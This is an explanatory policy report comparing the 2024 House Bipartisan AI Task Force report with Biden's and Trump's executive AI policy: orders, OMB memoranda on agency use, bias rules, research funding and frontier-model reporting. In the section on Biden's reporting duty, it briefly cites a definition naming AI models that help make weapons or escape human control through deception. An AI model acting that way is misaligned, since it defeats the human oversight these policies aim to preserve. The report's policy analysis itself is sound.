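# The House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and executive AI policy under Biden and Trump

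## The task force, its report and the executive orders around it

The House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a group of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats in the United States House of Representatives who spent most of 2024 studying what Congress should do about AI. On 17 December 2024 they published a 273-page report advising Congress. Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's main order on AI, was then still in force. Five weeks later President Donald Trump revoked it and began replacing it with his own orders, agency rules and strategy. Because members of both parties had agreed on the report, it provides a fixed baseline for comparing the policies of two opposed administrations.

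### The task force and its report

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, announced the task force on 20 February 2024. Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024) noted that a year of high-level forums and proposals had produced no legislation. The announcement from the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) asked the members to consider how to keep the country ahead in AI and which "guardrails" might be appropriate, and to produce a comprehensive report.

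Each leader appointed twelve members from the committees with a stake in AI. Two Californians led the group, Republican Jay Obernolte as chair and Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair. *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024) lists members ranging from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York to conservative Republicans such as Michael Cloud of Texas. Lieu described their work as conversations with experts, research and analysis among the members. They also consulted the House's standing committees, which would have to write any bills, and executive branch officials, who are listed in the report's second appendix.

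The report has 66 key findings. Its introduction counts 89 recommendations, while its opening letter counts 85. The difference is minor, but it is one reason to distrust any tally of how many recommendations a president has "adopted".

Seven principles run through the document. Congress should:

- ask whether an AI problem is really new or whether existing law already covers it;
- promote innovation;
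- protect people against risks and harms;
- equip the government to use AI itself;
- rely on sectoral regulation, which means oversight by the existing regulator of each field, such as medicine or finance;
- move in increments;
- keep humans at the centre of AI policy.

Obernolte put the most emphasis on regulating AI incrementally. "We think it is foolish to believe that we know enough about AI" to regulate it completely with one bill, he told an audience two weeks before the report's publication, according to Nextgov's *Forthcoming House AI report will call for incremental regulation* (2024). The European Union had just done the opposite with its AI Act, a single law covering many uses of AI.

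The members adopted their recommendations unanimously, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*, but gave up some precision to reach agreement. The final text endorses no specific bills. Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024) reported that disagreements over wording had made naming bills counterproductive, even when task force members had sponsored them. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the task force, said in FedScoop's *House AI task force releases final report* that earlier drafts had singled out individual bills, while the final one was mostly "flagging issues that Congress may want to consider getting involved in". Many recommendations therefore ask Congress to explore or examine an issue without specifying how far it should go.

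### What each instrument can do

Comparing the report with executive policy means comparing documents of quite different legal kinds.

| Instrument | From whom, to whom | What it can do | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report | House members to Congress | Advise; it binds nobody | Congress can simply ignore it |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Bind agencies and private parties, create powers, authorise spending | A later statute, or a court |
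| Executive order | President to federal agencies | Direct agencies within powers the president already has | A later order, a court, or in many cases a statute |
| OMB memorandum | Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, to agencies | Set binding rules for agencies, for instance on using and buying AI | A later memorandum |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Trump White House to agencies | Recommend actions, each of which needs its own legal authority | A new plan, or neglect |

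No statute gives presidents a general power to issue executive orders. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. Congress can override an order that rests on delegated power, and it can write an order's content into law. A president cannot use an order to spend more than Congress has appropriated.

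The larger weakness of executive orders is that a later president can reverse them without Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a rule about notices to workers. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in 2009.

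The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing power and data, shows the same tension in AI. Biden included it in his 2023 order, and the National Science Foundation launched a pilot within three months. Obernolte, a Republican committee chair, also wanted the programme, but in a statute, the CREATE AI Act, which cleared committees in both chambers in the last Congress but did not pass. When Trump withdrew Biden's order, FedScoop's *California Republican looks to codify NAIRR, establish select committee on AI* described the pilot's future as uncertain. The order had started the programme quickly, but without the bill it lacked the protection of a statute.

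The difference is visible in the U.S. Code, the compilation of federal statutes. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which organised federal AI research, appears there as law, and Executive Order 14110 appears beneath it in the notes.

### Biden's Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it opens with the claim that AI holds "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" and sets out eight principles for agencies to follow. These cover the safety and security of AI, innovation and competition, support for workers, equity and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad.

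Most of the order assigns tasks to federal bodies. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. Deadlines ran from 30 to 540 days, so the last would have fallen in April 2025, three months into the next presidency. Biden also used the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. The order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulatory agencies, which is a serious limit for a policy of sectoral regulation because those bodies oversee much of finance and communications.

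The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, checked 13 AI management and hiring requirements and reported in *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) that agencies had fully implemented all of them by June 2024. The White House had set up an AI council, the budget office had issued its guidance, and the personnel agency had reviewed its hiring rules.

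The audit shows that the order got agencies to act, but its scope was narrow. GAO chose requirements with early deadlines and clear deliverables, which are the ones an agency is most likely to meet, and some required an agency only to "consider" a step. Requirements met late could also count as "fully implemented". The General Services Administration issued its framework for approving new cloud technologies on 27 June 2024, though it was due in January. GAO did not assess whether AI in government became safer or whether agencies met the order's other requirements.

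Biden's principles overlap a good deal with the task force's. Both lists include innovation, protection from harm and better use of AI by government, and Biden's promise to enforce existing consumer protection laws is consistent with sectoral regulation. The two approaches differ most clearly in emphasis and method. Biden made equity a separate principle, called for "rigorous regulation" to protect civil rights, and wanted workers to have a say in AI through collective bargaining. He also acted in every area at once, which is hard to reconcile with Obernolte's bite-sized approach.

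The members left all of this out of the report. Its third appendix describes the order neutrally, as one item of existing federal policy. The members probably held back partly because they needed 24 signatures, since the Republicans were much franker in interviews.

### The handover

Obernolte said on 4 December 2024 that "there are a lot of pieces of the EO that we didn't believe in," Nextgov reported. Among other things, he objected to using the Defense Production Act to force disclosure of model capabilities, which could include proprietary information. But he did not want the whole order gone, and said the new administration would have to "weed through that and decide what to keep". He called protecting the AI Safety Institute, the federal model-testing body set up under Biden, a top priority.

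Some weeks before the task force published its report, Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican on the task force, told FedScoop that Biden's approach to AI was "more heavy-handed than I would have liked to have seen." She expected a more industry-driven approach from Trump.

The task force met Trump's technology transition team in the week before the report came out. On the day of publication, Obernolte was due to meet Johnson and David Sacks, the venture capitalist Trump had chosen to advise him on AI and cryptocurrency. Obernolte said the talks with the incoming administration covered what to do about Biden's order, which issues needed legislation, and how Congress and the White House might "harmonize" their efforts. No public record shows what effect the talks had on Trump's team.

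Trump had pledged to cancel Biden's order a year before the task force's report appeared. He promised at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 to do so on the first day of a new term, and the Republican Party put repeal into its platform in July 2024, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

The task force ended with its report, leaving no dedicated body in the House to hold Congress or the White House to the recommendations. Obernolte pushed for a select committee to carry them forward, but the existing committees resisted. MeriTalk's *Rep. Obernolte Optimistic CREATE AI Act Can Clear Congress* presents the report as a "checklist for future Congresses" and describes Obernolte as hopeful about the action plan the White House was then preparing.

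### Revocation and replacement

Trump kept the promise on 20 January 2025 with Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Biden's AI order is 59th among the 78 items it revokes. Trump's stated reasons concern diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation. AI appears only in the title of the revoked order.

Revoking Executive Order 14110 ended its instructions but did not automatically undo what agencies had already done under them. Trump instructed the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to rescind, replace or amend those actions "as appropriate". A separate review under the National Security Advisor covered all of Biden's national security memoranda, including one from October 2024 on AI. The revocation list did not include a late Biden order opening federal land to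 AI data centres, which Shivaram (2025), in *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies*, reported that Trump wanted to keep.

Three days later came Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register (2025) printed under the title *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Its opening paragraph has the order revoking "certain existing AI policies", but there is no revocation clause in it. The work is all review and planning. Trump set a new goal, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and gave three kinds of instruction:

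- Three White House advisers, Sacks among them, were to review everything done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with the new goal. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed.
- The budget office had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.
- The same three advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

Trump's revocation of Biden's order ended its principles and unfinished assignments but left some of its effects in place. Existing agency actions survived unless officials found that they conflicted with Trump's policy, and the budget office's memoranda remained in force until it replaced them in April 2025. Trump also kept Biden's definition of artificial intelligence, because both presidents had taken it from the National AI Initiative Act.

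In a letter of 17 March 2025, the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), Trump reported the revocation to Speaker Johnson, who had commissioned the task force's report. Congress did not vote on the revocation.

### Match, departure or gap

On each matter, executive policy is a match if it does what the task force advised, a departure if it does otherwise, and a gap if a president or agency acted where the task force gave no advice. The revocation of Biden's order is a gap, because the members described the order but took no position on whether it should stand.

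A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget may match a task force recommendation in substance without fully meeting it. If the task force wanted Congress to impose a requirement by statute, the memorandum gives agencies the same duty for now, but the next administration can remove it without a vote in Congress.

A match also does not prove influence, because the two branches had drawn on the same ideas for years. Trump signed an order promoting investment in AI research in February 2019 and another setting common principles for trustworthy AI in government in December 2020. Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act around the same time. These older measures remained in effect after Biden's order was revoked. For *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), GAO reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents and identified 94 current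 AI requirements with government-wide reach. Two of the six orders were Trump's from 2019 and 2020. An agency could therefore be doing what the task force recommended because of an instruction issued five years before the task force was created.

Executive policy may also have influenced the report. Task force members consulted executive officials while Biden's order was in force, so some recommendations may endorse what agencies were already doing. Where Biden's policy resembles the report, the report cannot have been the source.

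Better evidence of influence would be a White House document that cites the report or adopts a distinctive proposal that first appeared in it, or a change in the administration's position after the December meetings. Executive Order 14179 does not mention the task force. Sacks is a possible link, because Obernolte was due to meet him in December and in January he became one of the three people responsible for the action plan, but this shows only an opportunity for influence. The vague recommendations also make influence harder to establish. For example, the task force advised Congress to examine export control policy, and almost any administration that tightened or loosened those controls could claim to have followed that advice.

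## Rules for federal agencies that use AI

Biden and Trump both set rules for how agencies use AI through memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and the task force addressed the same subject in its Government Use chapter. The two administrations and the task force agree on more than the rhetoric around them suggests. They differ most on what the government must tell people when AI contributes to a decision against them.

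### Biden's memorandum

Shalanda Young, Biden's director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 28 March 2024 (Young, 2024). Its rules covered independent regulatory agencies, which Executive Order 14110 had left out, because Young used the definition of an agency in the AI in Government Act of 2020. That law also requires OMB to give agencies guidance on AI, and this requirement still applied after Trump revoked Biden's order.

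An agency first had to decide whether a use of AI was "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". A use was rights-impacting if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected a particular person or organisation, for instance their civil rights or their access to housing, credit or government services. It was safety-impacting if the output could significantly endanger human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

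Young added two lists of 14 purposes each that were presumed to meet the definition, including controlling electrical grids, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and deciding who is eligible for benefits. AI used for a listed purpose qualified if it would "significantly influence" the outcome. Only the agency's chief AI officer could decide that a listed use did not meet the definition, and the officer had to support that decision with a written risk assessment and report it to OMB within 30 days.

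Nine minimum practices applied to both kinds of use. Before using a system, the agency had to write an impact assessment, test the AI in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review the results. Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, review its risks at least once a year and deal with any new ones. It also had to train the operators, decide which actions the AI could not take without extra human oversight, and explain the system to the public in plain language.

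Six further practices applied to uses that affected rights:

- testing for discrimination before use;
- consulting the communities affected;
- monitoring for discrimination during use;
- notifying people when AI led to a decision against them;
- giving them human review;
- letting them opt out in favour of a human.

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the system. OMB could grant an extension of up to a year. A chief AI officer could also waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The memorandum did not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices.

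Young followed this in the autumn with M-24-18, a companion memorandum on buying AI responsibly. Agencies get much of their AI from vendors and cannot test or explain a product if the contract gives them no information about it.

### The task force's advice

The deadline passed sixteen days before the task force published its report. In the Government Use chapter, the members described M-24-10 without endorsing or rejecting it. They wanted Congress to build rules for AI on the laws that already govern federal information and computer systems, and to keep controls proportionate to risk. They also preferred "algorithmic-informed" decisions, in which an official weighs a model's output, to "algorithmic-based" ones, in which the output determines the decision.

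The members' most concrete proposal was that Congress require agencies by law to give people affected by a decision plain-language notice of AI's role in it, a way to appeal, and review by an independent human. Young had ordered something close to this nine months earlier, and the members may well have borrowed from her, but their proposal would add the protection of a statute.

### What Trump's budget office changed

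That protection would have mattered within four months, because on 3 April 2025 Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), and M-24-18 with M-25-22. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said agencies were falling behind on AI "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes."

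Vought merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI, and replaced the fifteen practices with seven: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, appeals and public feedback. Agencies must still stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. They must also keep their chief AI officers and publish inventories of their AI uses. The title of Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* fairly describes this structure. The Federation of American Scientists also found similar elements in the two memoranda, but described the new model as more flexible and driven by agencies.

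Some of that flexibility is older than it looks. The law firm Hunton, in *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies*, lists waivers among the key differences, but Young had allowed waivers on almost identical terms. The real loosening came in smaller changes to the text:

- A listed purpose now counts as high-impact only if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for the decision. Significant influence is no longer enough.
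- An official below the chief AI officer can decide that a listed use is not high-impact, by sending the chief AI officer written documentation. OMB sees it only on request.
- Pilot programmes of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.
- The new list has 15 entries and no longer names elections, detecting emotions or decisions about child custody, though the general definition could still cover them.

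Agencies also got another year, until 3 April 2026, to document practices that had mostly been due in December 2024. But the rules became stricter in one way, since an official must now sign the impact assessment to accept the risk.

Vought told agencies to favour buying AI developed and produced in the United States. The procurement advice in M-25-21 still covers competition between vendors and the government's rights to its own data, but it leaves out Young's suggestions that agencies consider the environmental impact of large models and take special care when buying biometric systems.

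The table sets out five safeguards that matter most to the people affected.

| Safeguard | M-24-10 (Biden) | The task force | M-25-21 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | When people use a service that relies on AI and is likely to affect them, and again if AI leads to a decision against them | Plain-language notice, required by statute | Public inventory; no general duty to notify individuals |
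| Opt-out | A human alternative where practicable, except for systems used solely against fraud, cyber incidents or crime | No recommendation | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Appeal | Human consideration and a possible remedy, where practicable | Appeal and independent human review, required by statute | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Human oversight | Agencies identify actions that AI may not take without extra oversight | Algorithms inform decisions; people make them | Oversight "suitable" for high-impact uses |
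| Discrimination testing | Compare performance across demographic groups, reduce harmful gaps, and stop if unlawful discrimination remains | Guard against discriminatory decisions; support technical evaluation | Assess effects on civil rights and monitor for violations; no required comparison between groups |

Vought's guidance matches the task force's position on appeals in substance, though not by statute and without explicitly requiring an independent reviewer. It also matches on human oversight and in its instruction that risk management be "proportionate to the anticipated risk". It clearly departs from the task force's position on notice. It also removes the opt-out, on which the task force took no position.

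Discrimination testing is harder to classify. Young's memo required agencies to measure whether a model was less accurate for some groups than others, and whether data such as an address could stand in for race or another protected characteristic. Vought's memo, M-25-21, requires them to describe any data about protected groups, plan for negative effects such as unlawful discrimination, and watch for violations of civil rights law. Agencies may still compare accuracy across groups, and careful ones will, but an agency that doesn't is unlikely to notice a gap. M-25-21 therefore only partly follows the task force's advice that agencies understand how their systems could discriminate.

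### One denied claim under three sets of rules

Suppose a benefits agency trains a model on past claims and uses it to flag new ones for denial. A caseworker signs each decision but usually denies the claims the model flags. The model flags a disabled man's claim, and the caseworker denies it.

M-24-10 presumed that AI used to decide eligibility for benefits affected people's rights. An agency using it had to tell people so when they applied, and point them to a public description of the system. If AI led to a denial, the agency had to notify the applicant of that and explain how to contact the agency and how to appeal if they had that right. The applicant could then ask for a human to reconsider the claim. Applicants could also ask at the outset for a human to handle the claim without AI, where practicable. They could not opt out if the agency used AI solely to detect fraud, but the agency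 still had to notify them.

The task force's proposed statute would give him a plain-language notice of the AI's role, an appeal, and review by an independent human, but no opt-out. How much it helped him would depend on its drafting, especially on whether he could sue the agency for ignoring it.

Under M-25-21, the agency could send its ordinary denial letter without mentioning the model. The man could find the system in the agency's public inventory if he knew to look. He should still have access to a human review and an appeal, and the agency can use its existing appeals process for both. But he does not know what to challenge, so he may send more medical evidence when the model misread his employment history.

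If the agency were only piloting the model, the exemption for pilots would require it to let him opt in or out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice. Oddly, he could lose that choice once the agency rolled the model out to everyone.

The agency might also argue that the model is not high-impact because the caseworker makes the decision. Vought partly ruled out that argument by providing that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The test is whether the flag is a principal basis for the denial, which is hard to dispute when the caseworker nearly always follows it. But if an official still documents that the flag is only one input among several, none of the seven practices applies.

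Neither memorandum creates rights for the public. If the agency had left the notice out in 2024, the man could not have used M-24-10 alone to make it comply. He would have had to rely on the laws governing the benefit, which often require notice of a denial and a hearing whether or not the agency used AI.

### Compliance in 2026

The evidence on compliance since the April 2026 deadline is patchy and comes mostly from individual agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report every high-impact use individually in their inventories. Agencies must also publish summaries of their waivers and of any decision that a listed use is not high-impact. Outsiders can use these records to check an agency's choices, but only if the agency classified its systems correctly.

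The Small Business Administration's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact AI uses and said the agency needed an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Vought had given large agencies 90 days from April 2025 to convene such boards. The inspector general's findings came more than a year after that deadline.

Under Vought's list, AI used for pre-employment screening and hiring in the federal government is presumed to be high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The two positions are compatible if officials make the decisions and the AI only assists them. But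 if a manager reads only the applications that a model ranks highest, the ranking has in effect eliminated the others.

An agency does not need a waiver for a system it classifies as ordinary, so even a full count of waivers would understate how many sensitive systems run without the minimum practices.

### Two meanings of bias

The task force's Civil Rights chapter is about the danger that flawed AI will lead to unfair decisions about jobs, housing or benefits. The members recommended keeping humans involved in highly consequential decisions and making sure agencies guard against discriminatory uses. They also wanted to give sectoral regulators the expertise to deal with AI, explore transparency for the people affected, and support technical standards and evaluations.

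Civil society groups disagreed about the value of these recommendations. In Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the bipartisan US House AI Task Force report*, Willmary Escoto of the digital rights group Access Now welcomed them, especially their attention to discriminatory decisions. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, credited the members with naming harms such as bias but found that the report offered few meaningful remedies and leaned heavily towards adoption. Her criticism is fair where the members ask Congress only to "explore" transparency, but less fair to the Government Use chapter, which proposes a quite specific duty of notice and appeal.

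On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It addresses another kind of bias, political slant in the large language models behind chatbots. Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers do not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

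The administration argues that officials and the public need reliable answers, and that developers have sometimes put diversity goals ahead of accuracy. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has said that the order mainly targets diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

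Critics see the order itself as a form of political pressure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the government would use its buying power to make companies conform to its views and abandon work on racial and gender bias. Neutrality is also hard to test, because people who disagree about gender or climate policy often disagree about which answer is neutral. Under the order, the agency paying for the model makes that judgment.

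Vought's guidance of December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), is drier than the order. Axios compared it to the way the government treats high-risk contracts. Agencies must ask each vendor for four things:

- its policy on acceptable uses;
- a summary document about the model, the system or its data;
- resources that help people use the model properly;
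- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Agencies can ask for more, such as results from tests that ask the model paired political questions, but should avoid demanding trade secrets such as model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy issued its instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, in May 2026.

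A vendor can largely comply by disclosing how it built and tested its model, which addresses some of the critics' fears. But the threat of termination remains, and Vought did not define "ideological dogma", so a cautious company might remove more than the principles require.

The task force made no recommendation on the political views of models that the government buys, which the order addresses. The order also does not replace the discrimination tests that Vought dropped from M-24-10. The model that flagged the disabled man's claim predicts outcomes from data and is probably not a language model, so the order would not normally apply to it. Even a language model that answers political questions impartially could wrongly flag disabled people's claims more often than other people's.

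In its AI Action Plan, published the same day as the order, the White House also recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI.

How far that departs from the task force's advice depends on what NIST deletes. Under one passage of the 2023 framework, organisations should prioritise diversity and inclusion in the teams that manage AI risk. Under another, they should evaluate systems for fairness and bias and document the results. Deleting only the passage about teams would still fit the task force's support for technical evaluations, but deleting both would go against it. The changes matter less to federal agencies than to private companies that rely on the framework, because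 Vought left it out of M-25-21, although Young had encouraged agencies to use it.

### Hiring people who understand AI

All of these safeguards need staff who can test a model, question its output and hear an appeal. The task force found that the government did not clearly understand what AI skills it needed. It advised Congress to identify those needs, open different routes into federal service and support skills-based hiring.

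Vought agreed in M-25-21, which "strongly encouraged" agencies to recruit and keep technical staff, especially people with experience of running AI systems. But Trump had frozen federal civilian hiring on his first day in office, and in March 2025 the General Services Administration closed 18F, its in-house team of software experts. The administration changed direction in December 2025 when it announced the US Tech Force, a programme to recruit about 1,000 technologists into government for two-year terms. The task force had this kind of alternative route in mind, although short terms do little to build permanent expertise.

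The cuts made the task force's advice harder to follow, though they did not directly contradict it, because the task force never recommended a size for the federal workforce. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that in October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. Biden, Trump and the task force all agreed on human oversight as a safeguard, and M-25-21 still requires it for every high-impact system without a waiver or pilot exemption.

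## Research, testing and oversight of AI developers

M-25-21 covers only the AI that agencies use. Trump's main policy document on research, infrastructure and the companies that build AI is the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, signed it with David Sacks and Marco Rubio.

The Artificial Intelligence Action Plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Hujber, writing for SSTI, which promotes regional innovation in the United States, counted more than 90 actions across them. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, notes that the White House framed AI as a race with China and dominance in AI as the basis of national security.

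### The plan and the report compared

| Matter | The task force's advice | Executive policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for researchers | Widen access to computing power | Build on the NAIRR pilot and make it last | Match |
| AI in schools | Invest in AI education and train teachers | Give AI skills priority in education funding | Match |
| Model evaluation | Support the science of testing AI | Build a network of testing bodies, with CAISI testing for security risks | Match |
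| Open models | Encourage them and keep watching the risks | Encourage them | Match |
| Biological and chemical threats | Judge AI by the risk it adds | Test models; screen orders for synthetic DNA | Match on testing, gap on screening |
| Energy supply | Plan new power plants and lines | Speed up permits and get more from the grid | Match |
| Who pays for the grid | Mainly the customers who benefit | Nothing in the plan; a company pledge in 2026 | Partial match, late |
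| Export controls | Left for future study | Enforce them harder and extend them | Gap |
| Research funding | Sustain it | Request to cut the National Science Foundation by more than half | Departure |

*Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing on 14 January 2026, lists researchers' access to computing power, AI education in schools and model evaluation among the "many" Task Force recommendations that align with the plan. Obernolte chaired the subcommittee that held the hearing, so he had an interest in stressing the agreement.

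Even so, the paper does not claim that the task force's report influenced the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It introduces the report with the word "Separately", and traces the plan to Trump's order of January 2025 and more than 10,000 public comments. The plan's introduction cites the same order and a speech by Vice President JD Vance, but does not credit the task force.

The committee's three examples also predate the task force's report. Congress asked for a study of the NAIRR in 2020, Biden's Commerce Department set up a model-testing institute in 2023, and the Science Committee passed two bills on AI in schools in 2024. Kratsios and Obernolte could therefore have reached the same positions independently.

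Agreement on computing access did lead to action. The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced an operations centre for the NAIRR after the plan came out, so the pilot survived despite looking uncertain in January 2025. NSF also put $75 million into a set of open AI models for science, and the chipmaker Nvidia is adding $77 million. But Obernolte's CREATE AI Act was still a bill at the time of the hearing, and the sums are small compared with the $2.6 billion over six years that the programme's designers had estimated in 2023.

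President Trump created a task force on AI education in April 2025 and a national competition for students and teachers. The House task force had placed more emphasis on curricula and teacher training, which cost more and take longer.

Open models are those whose weights anyone can download. In July 2024, Biden's Commerce Department advised against restricting them immediately. The House task force later found limited evidence for restrictions, and Trump's White House went further by promoting open models. Three groups with different politics thus reached much the same view within a year.

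The members applied similar reasoning to biological and chemical weapons. They wanted Congress to look at marginal risk, or the danger a model adds to what a person could already do with textbooks and a search engine. A model that only repeats published instructions for growing a bacterium adds little risk, but one that can work out why a particular culture keeps failing may add much more. In line with this advice, the White House assigned CAISI to test for such dangers. The White House also wanted to require federally funded research institutions to use screening for synthetic DNA and checks on customers. Biden had also pursued screening, which is useful whether or not a would-be attacker has used AI.

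The members were more specific about energy, advising that the customers who benefit from new infrastructure should bear most of its cost, so that households do not pay for power lines built for data centres. The plan concentrated on supply, through faster permits and better use of the existing grid. A companion order signed the same day offered federal financial support to data centre projects that need more than 100 megawatts or have at least $500 million from their main sponsor. In March 2026 several large technology companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the power their data centres need. The pledge comes close to the task force's principle, but it does not bind the state regulators who set most electricity rates.

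The task force left export controls for later study. The White House recommended stricter enforcement of semiconductor controls and new controls on subsystems of chipmaking machines. At the same time, Trump ordered a programme to promote American chips, models and cloud services abroad, and in December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved buyers in China. None of this departs from the task force's report, which recommended neither tightening nor loosening the controls.

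### Research money

The task force credited decades of federal spending on basic research with making modern AI possible, and advised Congress to maintain that spending. The administration's fiscal 2026 budget request instead proposed cutting NSF's budget from roughly $9 billion to about $3.9 billion, and cutting $325 million, more than a quarter, from the budget of NIST, which houses CAISI.

The White House answered that it would protect AI and quantum research within the smaller total. This would have spared many computer science grants, but the members' argument was about basic research in general. Much of what AI researchers use came from mathematics, statistics and neuroscience, and few of the people who funded that work could have labelled it "AI" in advance. The plan also gave NSF new jobs, including automated laboratories, secure datasets and school programmes, two months after the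 White House had proposed to halve the agency's budget. NSF had cancelled more than a thousand grants in the spring of 2025, many in science education.

Congress largely refused the cuts. In January 2026 it gave NSF $8.75 billion, about 3% less than the year before, and rejected the proposed reduction at NIST. Congress thus stayed much closer to the task force's advice on research money than the White House did. Legislators of both parties have long defended NSF, whose grants reach universities in every state, so they needed little persuading from the report.

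### Biden's reporting duty

The sharper disagreement is over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Biden's Executive Order 14110 had the Commerce Department require reports from their developers, using the Defense Production Act's powers to collect information from industry.

The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which Biden defined as large, broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security. The definition gave three examples of such a threat: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Because nobody could measure those abilities reliably, the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce wrote something better:

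- for most models, more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, more than 10²³;
- for computing clusters, a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast connections between machines in one data centre.

A cluster at the threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. Real training runs are less efficient and would take several weeks. By outside estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model when Biden signed the order, had taken about a fifth as many operations, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

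Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, and how they secured the weights and the training process. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, and expected it to apply to no more than 15 companies. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

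The reporting duty did not let officials stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, even after the company had reported terrible test results to them.

### The task force's line, and the institute that survived

The task force made no recommendation on whether to keep the reporting duty. Its members supported sectoral regulation and small steps, and they wanted Congress to focus on demonstrable harms. For risks that are still uncertain, they wanted better evaluation science first.

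That order of priorities is sensible if the harms arrive gradually. A drug regulator, for example, can find out how a diagnostic tool fails and adjust its rules. It works less well for a general-purpose model that could help someone attack a power grid. The demonstrated harm may be a blackout, and no sectoral regulator oversees the model. The members' support for evaluation partly answers this objection, since a good test can demonstrate a danger before anyone is harmed.

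The AI Safety Institute at NIST was the obvious body to run such tests, and Obernolte wanted to protect it. The Science Committee had passed his AI Advancement and Reliability Act in 2024 to authorise a similar centre, but the task force did not recommend a separate statute for the institute.

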